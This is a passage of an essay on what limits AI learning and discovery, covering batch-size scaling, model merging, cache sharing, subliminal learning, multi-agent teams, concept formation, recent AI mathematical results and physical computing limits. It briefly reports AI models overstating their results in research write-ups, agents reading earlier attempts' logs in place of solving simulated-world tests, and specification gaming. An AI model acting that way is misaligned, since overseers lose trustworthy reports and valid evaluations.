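McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when averaging over more examples stops helping. Each example produces a slightly different proposed change to the weights. Part of that change is useful for the whole subject, and the rest is noise specific to the example. Averaging reduces the noise, which lets the learner safely take a bigger step. Once the noise is small, adding another thousand examples barely alters the average. The learner can't start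 the next step early, because the best change depends on the weights the last step produced.

In their model, a step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + C/B) as much progress as a step with no noise, where C is a constant called the critical batch size. If a noiseless learner needs Smin steps to reach some level of skill, a real one needs S = Smin × (1 + C/B). The number of examples it reads is E = S × B, or Smin × (B + C). This is smallest when batches are tiny, so the fewest possible examples, Emin, is Smin × C. Putting these together gives:

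(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Steps (fewest possible = 1) | Examples (fewest possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Getting within 10 percent of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples. Beyond that, adding more copies can reduce the steps by at most another 9 percent.

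The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured about 20 images for a small network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, and estimated at least 10 million observations for a program that played the team video game Dota 2. The critical batch size also typically grew at least tenfold during training, because a learner picks up the broad patterns first and what remains is harder to separate from the noise. Large groups of copies therefore help most with difficult subjects and in the later stages of learning.

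Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) revised the numbers in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training partly trained language models with different batch sizes to find the size at which results got worse. This critical size rose from near zero at the start of training and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise-based method that McCandlish and colleagues had proposed gave an estimate that was too low by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues also trained a model with a billion parameters in 43 percent fewer steps, with slightly better results, by starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice.

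Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the 2018 formula fails under a training schedule that many developers now use. Beyond a certain level of skill, training with larger batches took fewer examples in total, whereas the formula predicts more. Their replacement curve still has a minimum number of steps, and *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a similar minimum for a newer training method. Extra copies can therefore greatly shorten learning but can't reduce it to a single step.

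### Waiting for the other chips

Those steps take time, partly because the chips have to exchange results before each one can finish. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates how large a model developers could train in a fixed time:

N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × layers × delay)

N is the number of parameters, t is the training time and B is the batch size in tokens. The 80 comes from assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and four exchanges between chips per layer in each step. With three months of training, four million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of nine millionths of a second per exchange, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations.

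Efficiency would fall long before that. Epoch AI estimated that beyond 2 × 10^28 operations, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. That threshold was 400 times the largest known training run, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach it in about three years. But the estimate depends heavily on how fast batches can grow. Using a newer estimate of that growth, Epoch AI found that efficiency would hold up to about 3 × 10^30 operations.

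Epoch AI's later analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, extrapolates to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a model trained on 2,000 trillion. At that size, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 1.8 million steps, and could finish in 100 days if each step took just under five seconds. Developers could spread the run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would need about a fifth of a second to exchange their changes, which would lengthen training by at most 5 percent. The analysis assumes that the chips within each site already work together smoothly, which is itself a difficult engineering problem. The run would be 100 times as large as the one behind Grok 4, the largest at the time, so delays between distant sites need not prevent much larger runs.

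Copies can also exchange their changes less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps before the groups combine their results. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that this could give better results than ordinary training on the same amount of text, with less than a hundredth of the communication. But adding groups makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result. That increase would be small compared with the gain from 10,000 times the hardware, but nobody has tested the method on that scale.

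### Copies that have grown apart

Copies of a model can train separately for much longer than 500 steps. Suppose one copy has trained for months on tax law and another on chemistry, and a company wants one model that knows both. Engineers can average the two sets of weights. To see whether this works, they move gradually from one set of weights to the other and measure the model's errors along the way. If errors rise in between, researchers say a barrier separates the models.

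*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that this barrier grew as the specialised models trained for longer, but remained moderate even when they had trained far too long. These models were adapters on a shared model, which limited how far they could diverge. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared starting point the most important condition for models to stay connected in this way.

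Merging many specialist models brings diminishing returns. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the improvement came from the first few specialists. After that, each doubling of their number roughly halved the remaining distance to a limit, which was better for larger models. Merging even a thousand specialists therefore can't fully make up for a network that is too small.

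Two models trained separately from the start are harder to merge. If an engineer swaps two units in a network along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. Two networks can therefore have the same skills in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Tianyi Li, 2026) used training to find rearrangements of both networks that lined them up without changing what they did. When medium-sized language models were aligned this way, their average predicted ordinary text about as well as the original models, but that doesn't show that it kept the facts only one of them had learned.

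Models can also share what they have just read without changing their weights, by passing on their cache, the intermediate results they store as they read. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave one copy of a small model a passage containing the answer to a question, and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. On its own, the second copy answered 18 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 66.5 percent when it read the full passage. With access to the first copy's cache alongside its own, and a small adapter trained for the purpose, it did as well as if it had read the full passage.

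With a model from another family, no method the researchers tried raised accuracy above the original 18 percent. Even small differences within one model mattered. When they replaced part of the correct cache with the most similar entries the same model had produced on other texts, the model got nothing right.

Translating caches between models may help. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained translators for pairs of models in the Qwen3 family and tested them on material that only the sending model had seen. The translated caches beat written messages in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. But Deng and colleagues cite another controlled study in which hidden messages matched text but never beat it. A review of 18 methods, *Beyond tokens* (2026), concludes that the evidence doesn't show a general advantage over text, which also works between any two models and lets people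 check what the models tell each other.

A translator may also work only for the task it was trained on. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the first attempts to reuse a hidden channel on different tasks brought no detectable benefit. English works for both tax law and chemistry, which is a considerable advantage for a group of minds with varied work.

### Learning to love wolves from numbers

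Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, avoids the problem of mismatched weights. People teach in essentially the same way, but a model can write millions of examples. The student learns only what the examples show, though. Genewein and colleagues point out that watching someone else's decisions may not reveal what caused the results. If a doctor gives a new drug only to the strongest patients, a student who sees them recover but doesn't know how they were chosen may credit the drug.

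A student model can also pick up a trait that its training examples don't mention. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers and trained a second model on those numbers alone. The second model then named cats more often as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and found it only when the two models started out identical or closely matched. This is probably because corresponding weights have the same function in both models, so a change that makes the second model's numbers more like the first's also makes its other answers more like the first's.

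In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. A model mentioned wolves in about 9 percent of its answers before training, and in about 50 percent after an adapter was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. But when the researchers left out the standard instruction that opened every training example, the figure was only 13 percent. The effect was also weaker when the adapter was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of using adapters. This may not explain the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it adapts them for customers.

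This is a poor way to pool knowledge. A fondness for wolves takes far less information to convey than a chemistry course, and even the fondness often failed to transfer. However, the need for a shared starting point is consistent with the results on merging and caches.

There is also evidence that separately trained models come to represent things in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found broadly similar features in different models, although their layers don't match up one to one. These similarities make it possible to translate between models. But in Deng and colleagues' experiment, a cache could be very similar to the right one and still be useless. Models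 can hold nearly the same information but organise it differently, so one model may misread what another has stored.

### Would AI need specialists?

As the amount to learn has grown, human inventors have specialised and worked in larger teams. One large language model already covers medicine, law and programming, and each new copy starts with all of that knowledge, so a team of copies has less need for separate specialists. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial. The agents are usually the same general model with different instructions, and much of their advantage comes from working at the same time.

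Saving computation is still one reason to specialise, since using a model's knowledge of law to answer a question about plumbing would be wasteful. But dividing a single model into experts saves much of that computation without requiring anyone to coordinate separate minds. The model in Epoch AI's 23-site example uses only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token.

Catastrophic forgetting is a better reason to keep separate specialists, since a copy trained on only one subject can't lose that knowledge by learning another. Two copies that worked with different clients for six months would also come to know different things, and the company would have to merge them, translate between them or have them read each other's notes.

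Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI in charge of a large organisation could talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management. But it would still have to read the replies. If 10,000 agents each sent a report of 1,000 tokens, the reports would total 10 million tokens, ten times the capacity of a million-token context window. The AI could divide the reading among copies, but something would still have to combine their summaries.

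So far, adding agents has often helped less than one might expect. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 records of agents working together. The gains over a single agent were often minimal, and one of the three main kinds of problem was agents failing to work together. The paper also describes work by Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that agents talking to each other can reach an agreement that looks like evidence but isn't.

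If three agents each have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them adopt the third's answer, the vote is unanimous but still right only 80 percent of the time. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be little more reliable than one.

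Adding agents helps more when they can divide a task and check one another's work. OpenAI's agents could share partial results on the Navier–Stokes problem because a computer could test any agent's proof. Without such a test, an early mistake can spread through the whole group. Even then, a new copy would face a lighter burden of knowledge than a human newcomer, because it would only have to catch up on what the others had learned since they last combined their weights.

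## Does absorbing knowledge amount to understanding it?

Copies of a machine intelligence that share everything they have read still have only the concepts in that reading, plus any they form themselves. A concept such as "force" or "gene" lets a mind treat many cases as one, but someone had to think of it before anyone could teach it. Some researchers expect forming new concepts to remain a limit for machines after they have overcome the other limits on learning. People's poor communication is one reason to think they have an advantage in forming concepts.

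Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how much a mind can compute with how much it can tell others, and calls the ratio its embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

| | Computing power (operations per second) | Bandwidth (bits per second) | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10 |
| Person | 10^18 | 100 | 10^16 |

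The brain's computing power is the least certain number, because it comes from an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain. The human bandwidth is a rounded-up estimate for talking or reading. If we used Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second instead, the human factor would be 10^17. The gap is so wide that errors of this size hardly matter.

Lawrence likens the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres. People can't consult a shared model of the world, so each has to build their own, and it has to include other people. He describes someone coming home to find their partner, whose mother is seriously ill, sitting in silence. They go straight to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears, realising that the other person knows. The sound of the kettle can convey this only because each already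 has a detailed model of the other.

A narrow channel between minds may produce abstraction, because only compact ideas fit through it and people who depend on one another's ideas have to condense their experience. Griffiths makes a similar argument about human limits in general. Some experimental evidence also supports the idea. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram notes that something like concepts readily emerges when researchers train neural networks to pass data through a bottleneck that imitates communication between minds.

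### Compression without a narrow channel

Limited storage, like talking, forces a mind to compress what it learns. At one bit per character, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contain about 60 trillion bits. The version with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter, so its training text contains about 240 times more information than it can memorise. It has to keep general patterns, as Morris and colleagues saw when their networks reached capacity. A mind with a high-bandwidth channel can therefore still form abstractions.

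The embodiment factor also depends on which channel you measure. Copies that exchange weights have a very wide channel, but a language model that answers in text does not. Suppose the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, and each token carries about four bits. It then performs about 500 billion operations per bit. In orders of magnitude, that is much closer to Lawrence's figure for people than to his figure for a desktop computer.

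Compression doesn't guarantee useful concepts. Wolfram says that today's networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", which are clusters of similar internal activity, whereas human languages have about 30,000 common words. Most of the clusters have no name. He asks whether these concepts would be useful elsewhere or are just by-products of compressing one set of data.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues suggests that a model can learn from data without understanding the law behind it. They gave a model the orbits of planets in simulated systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from these orbits, according to Zhang (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*. But when the researchers looked for the law it had learned,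 they found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

This gives some support to a weaker form of the argument from narrow channels. A learner with limited storage benefits from any pattern that helps it predict, including a patchwork of rules that each work in only one situation. Someone who has to explain gravity to a student has a further reason to look for a single law. Engineers could give a machine the same reason by rewarding it for short explanations that work across many systems, so the advantage need not be limited to people.

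### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a more general version of this worry, the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. It holds that AI systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be confined to the concepts people already have. They could still look superhuman, because they would combine those concepts with superhuman speed and memory. Lerchner bases the hypothesis on the argument that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts. In his view, an agent that experiences the world must first connect physical reality with symbols.

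To illustrate the hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. They argue that current models inherit ideas such as force and causality from people and have no mechanism for discovering them from scratch.

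The prediction is probably right, but the thought experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The model would lack measurements as well as concepts. Nobody before Newton had measured the small drift in Mercury's orbit or the spectrum of light from a hot oven. As the dispute over the falling apple showed, a learner needs such measurements to prefer one theory to another. People took more than two centuries and a great many experiments to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's.

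It is also unclear what kind of experience Lerchner's argument requires. If an agent needs only sensors and a way to act on the world, engineers can supply both. If it needs conscious experience, the barrier rests on a claim about consciousness that is more disputed than the barrier.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how serious the barrier is. They note that large groups of systems might outdo people even if confined to human concepts. Systems could also learn to form concepts directly from raw sensor data, but they would then have to test those concepts against the world, so the limit on concepts would largely become the limit on experiments.

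### Relativity from 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed turning the thought experiment into a real test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

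Starting from 1911 makes the task much easier than starting before Newton. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations that describe it.

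In *LLMs can't jump*, DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't do abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for something puzzling, often from very little data. He distinguishes it from deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, and induction, which infers a rule from many cases and their outcomes. In a letter to a friend, Einstein drew abduction as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by ordinary deduction. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of the jump. He proposes giving models a realistic simulation of the physical world to reason with.

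Testing this is hard because a modern model has been trained on texts about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling the model to answer as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts.

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained his model only on data from before 1900. He then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang reports that the model once suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics in the style of its sources without grasping how the phenomena were related.

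In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) presented talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to program, even though its training text predates digital computers. After seeing a few examples in Python, talkie solved some problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That takes some idea of what it means to undo an operation, but it is far simpler than discovering relativity.

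### Keeping the future out

Models trained on old texts often learn about events after their cutoff date, because archives contain misdated documents and old books with modern introductions. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite a filter meant to remove such material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for these leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

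Cleaning the text can also introduce modern knowledge. Ordinary scanning software misreads old print so often that a model trained on its output learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 percent. Modern AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes inserted modern facts. The team also used Anthropic's Claude models to teach talkie how to hold a conversation, and acknowledges that this inevitably influenced talkie's behaviour.

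These models are also weak by the standards of 2026. Llama 3 trained on 58 times as much text as talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. With today's training methods, there may never be enough text from before 1911 to build a model as strong as the best current ones. So we can't conclude much from the failures so far about whether a strong model could make Einstein's leap. Researchers could run a much better test if they could train a model to learn as much from 100 million words as a child does.

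Another approach is to keep the modern model and disguise the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations from five episodes, three of them historical, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. One pair concerned quasicrystals, whose atoms form a pattern that never repeats. The chemist Linus Pauling had tried to explain them away as ordinary crystals grown together.

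With the real names, the model was right in 87 percent of trials. When the researchers replaced every name, it was right in 48 percent, about the same as guessing. The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100 percent either way because the theory's central formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model had apparently memorised which explanation won and couldn't infer it. The test used a small model and only 60 trials per condition, but it would be easy to repeat with a stronger model.

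Researchers can also invent a world that nobody has written about. The British research agency ARIA (2026) described tests in which AI agents had to discover the rules of hidden simulated worlds by experiment. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents looked through them instead of working out the rules.

### Why did models make no new connections?

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models hadn't made discoveries. The models had memorised a large part of what people have written, yet Patel knew of no new connection they had made that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much about medicine would notice that two findings pointed to a cure.

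People have occasionally made discoveries by connecting separate bodies of research. In 1988 the information scientist Don Swanson compared research on migraine with research on magnesium, two sets of papers that rarely cited each other. He found eleven indirect links, which suggested that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraines.

One possible answer to Patel was that nothing prompted the models of 2023 to look for links between distant facts. A model that predicts the next word doesn't compare two such facts unless the text calls for it. People seldom notice such links by chance either. Swanson found his because he was looking for them. Another possible answer was that models stored knowledge in a form that didn't support this kind of reasoning, in which case more time to think wouldn't have helped. In 2026, models given plenty of time began to make new connections in mathematics.

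### One unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, it has 12. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which makes them also five steps away in a straight line, because 3² + 4² = 5².

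With well-chosen spacings, the number of such neighbours grows as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that in some arrangements the number grows like a fixed power of n.

The proof used algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with distances between points. Mathematicians can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with much richer number systems, which produce far more unit distances. It then used a theory from the 1960s to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but hadn't expected them to answer this question.

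Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the result a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. Mullainathan added that, unlike Einstein's breakthrough, it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Even so, it is the kind of connection Patel had been asking for, between two fields that few people know equally well.

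### Undoing a polynomial

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one formula turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting y² undoes it. This formula also leaves areas unchanged. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if such a formula uses only polynomials and scales area or volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomials can undo it.

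In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false for three or more variables. The counterexample sends two different starting points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Checking it takes little more than calculating the stretching factor and putting in the two points.

Finding the counterexample was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) judged it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force. Three polynomials of degree 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 possibilities. To keep the stretching factor constant, up to 454 terms have to cancel. A successful search therefore has to use the structure of the problem to decide where to look.

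The counterexample consists of ordinary polynomials and uses only concepts that mathematicians had in 1939, but they had no way to search the enormous number of possibilities. The unit distance proof depended much more on seeing that tools from one field would work in another.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

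The AI company Prime Intellect reached a similar conclusion when it gave research agents a task with a clear score and no access to the internet. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and every part of the best solutions resembled published work. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

Stronger models do seem to make bolder changes. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models competed to speed up the training of an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable went further and introduced new ideas.

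Epoch AI's comparison is harsh on the models because the human method was picked for its success from the many that people have tried. An average researcher with the same budget might also have achieved very little. Still, Fable's 2 percent here is striking, given that it contributed to solving an 87-year-old problem in algebra. One likely reason for the difference is that a mathematician or a model can test an idea in algebra almost for free, whereas testing a training method requires an experiment that costs money and gives noisy results.

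These results answer Patel's question as far as recombination goes. Models can now join ideas from distant fields, and in mathematics they have done so where experts had failed for decades. Nobody has yet shown that a model can form a concept on the scale of force or spacetime. However, there is no sharp line between recombining ideas and forming a new concept. General relativity also combined existing parts, including geometry that Einstein took from Riemann. One practical test of a new concept is whether other people use it for problems it wasn't made for. It is too early to know whether the small abstractions in the unit distance proof will pass this test.

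### Are some truths closed to every mind?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks every kind of mind is unable to understand some things, however much it studies. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and a person can grasp still more. Since human minds also evolved, McGinn expects them to have such limits too.

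McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People can observe their experiences by looking inward and neurons by examining a brain, but neither method shows them both. He argues that concepts formed from either source will never explain the link, although the explanation may be perfectly natural and another kind of mind might find it easy. On this view, an artificial mind would also have gaps in what it could understand, perhaps different from ours. If it took all its concepts from human writing, it might share our gaps, which would be a version of Lerchner's barrier.

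The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the most serious objection to McGinn. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and nobody has given a clear example of a question that people can understand but whose answer they could never understand. People also understand a good deal about quantum particles, which behave like nothing they have seen. McGinn can reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. That is true, but it shows only that permanent gaps in understanding are possible, not how to tell such a gap from a problem that is merely hard.

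The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A superior mind's reasoning would also be a computation, so people could follow it with enough time and memory, and they can use computers to get more of both. He concludes that an AI might be faster than a person or remember more, but nothing it understood would be beyond people in principle.

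Carrying out the steps of a computation isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could calculate by hand every operation in a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and learn nothing about proteins. Hand calculation would also be too slow. A model with a trillion parameters performs about two trillion operations for each token, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 63,000 years to produce a single token. Deutsch could reply that a good explanation is often much shorter than the calculation behind it, but the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that every truth has an explanation short enough for a human to grasp.

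Wolfram thinks many truths have no such explanation, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow every step. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without tracing the Moon's path day by day, but no comparable formula gives the weather on a particular day next year. But he says any irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut works. Concepts and scientific laws capture these shortcuts.

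In this picture, a bigger brain could hold more shortcuts in mind and build longer chains of abstractions on top of them. It could also know enough fields to make what Wolfram calls "grand analogies" between them, which is a fair description of the unit distance proof. A larger vocabulary would require longer training. But no finite brain could reach the end, and some things would remain too hard for any brain. Wolfram suspects, for example, that combinators, a notation that builds all of computation from a few purely abstract symbols, are beyond anything that works like a brain, whatever its size.

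This obstacle lies in the world, whereas McGinn's lies in how one species forms concepts. It also limits Deutsch's optimism, since a mind that can explain a system's rules may still have no quick way to work out their consequences.

The main weakness of Wolfram's position is that irreducibility applies to exact predictions, and understanding rarely requires those. An engineer who wants to know the pressure in a tyre doesn't have to follow each molecule of air. His theory allows for such shortcuts but doesn't predict how many useful ones remain, or how much larger a brain would have to be to find them. He also relies on the conjecture that nearly all systems that aren't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. For most natural systems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Mathematicians had missed the route from number theory to unit distances for 80 years, so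 a machine built in 2026 could find at least some of the remaining shortcuts.

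## What limits does physics set?

A machine that searches for such shortcuts has to store what it finds, use energy on each step and send signals between its parts. Physics limits all three, in brains and computers alike. The four most important limits are the minimum energy needed to erase information, the maximum information that fits in a given space, the maximum number of steps a system can take per second, and the maximum speed of signals.

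### Erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (a different Landauer from the one who estimated human memory) argued that erasing a bit must give off heat. A one-bit memory with unknown contents could be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it in one known state, which makes the memory more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to absorb some heat and become more disordered. The minimum is:

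E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature and slightly higher at body temperature. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates that the brain's 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second at the body-temperature minimum.

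Brains and AI chips both use far more energy than the physical minimum. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, so each one uses 10 to 100 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. For AI chips, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) assumes 250 billion arithmetic operations per joule, or about 1.4 billion times the minimum for each. The gap is smaller for the newest chips, and smaller still if we count the dozen or more bits that one arithmetic operation can erase, but it remains large. Part of it exists because each operation uses many transistors. A single transistor uses about 10^−17 joules to switch, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which is only about 3,500 times the minimum.

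*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain computes with only 1.26 times the minimum energy that physics allows. But this estimate assumes 6 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second, whereas *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a usual range of 10^15 to 10^17. The 2025 estimate also counts only 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts.

The limit could matter more for emulations. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) suggests that a very detailed digital simulation of a brain, run on 20 watts, might come close to Landauer's minimum. But an uploaded mind could use more power.

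### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. One such gate takes two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. If the second bit starts as 0, it ends up as a copy of the first, and applying the gate again undoes the copying.

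Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that programmers can convert any computation into reversible steps with a modest increase in time and memory, so in principle a calculation has no minimum energy. But a computer that works this way must run slowly to produce little heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that running one at 3 percent of full speed would cut its heat output to a thousandth. Correcting errors also uses energy, because it turns several possible faulty states into one correct state and erases the difference between them.

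Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with a free supply of blank memory could take in any amount of information while releasing almost no heat. But preparing blank memory takes energy, and a machine that reuses old memory has to erase it first. A learner that can't keep adding memory is therefore subject to Landauer's minimum, because it has to overwrite something to store anything new.

### Space and steps

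The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information in any region of space:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here, I is the information in bits, E is the total energy inside the region, including the energy equivalent of its mass, R is the region's radius, c is the speed of light, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The limit exists because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to tell apart states that are too similar, so a region of finite size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. An isolated mind of fixed size must therefore eventually repeat itself.

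For a 1.5-kilogram brain with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Zheng and Meister's upper limit for what synapses could store, 5 × 10^14 bits, is about 5 × 10^27 times smaller. A quarter-gram, one-terabyte memory card stores about 8 × 10^24 times less than its own bound allows. Per gram, the card holds about a hundred times as much as Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain.

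Nobody knows how to build a memory anywhere near Bekenstein's bound. Sandberg also cites a more practical design for molecular memory, which would use about ten atoms per bit and store 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. A brain-sized memory of this kind would hold about 6 × 10^24 bits, still ten billion times the upper limit for synapses.

Energy also limits speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the highest rate at which a system can move from one fully distinguishable state to another:

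rate ≤ 4E / h

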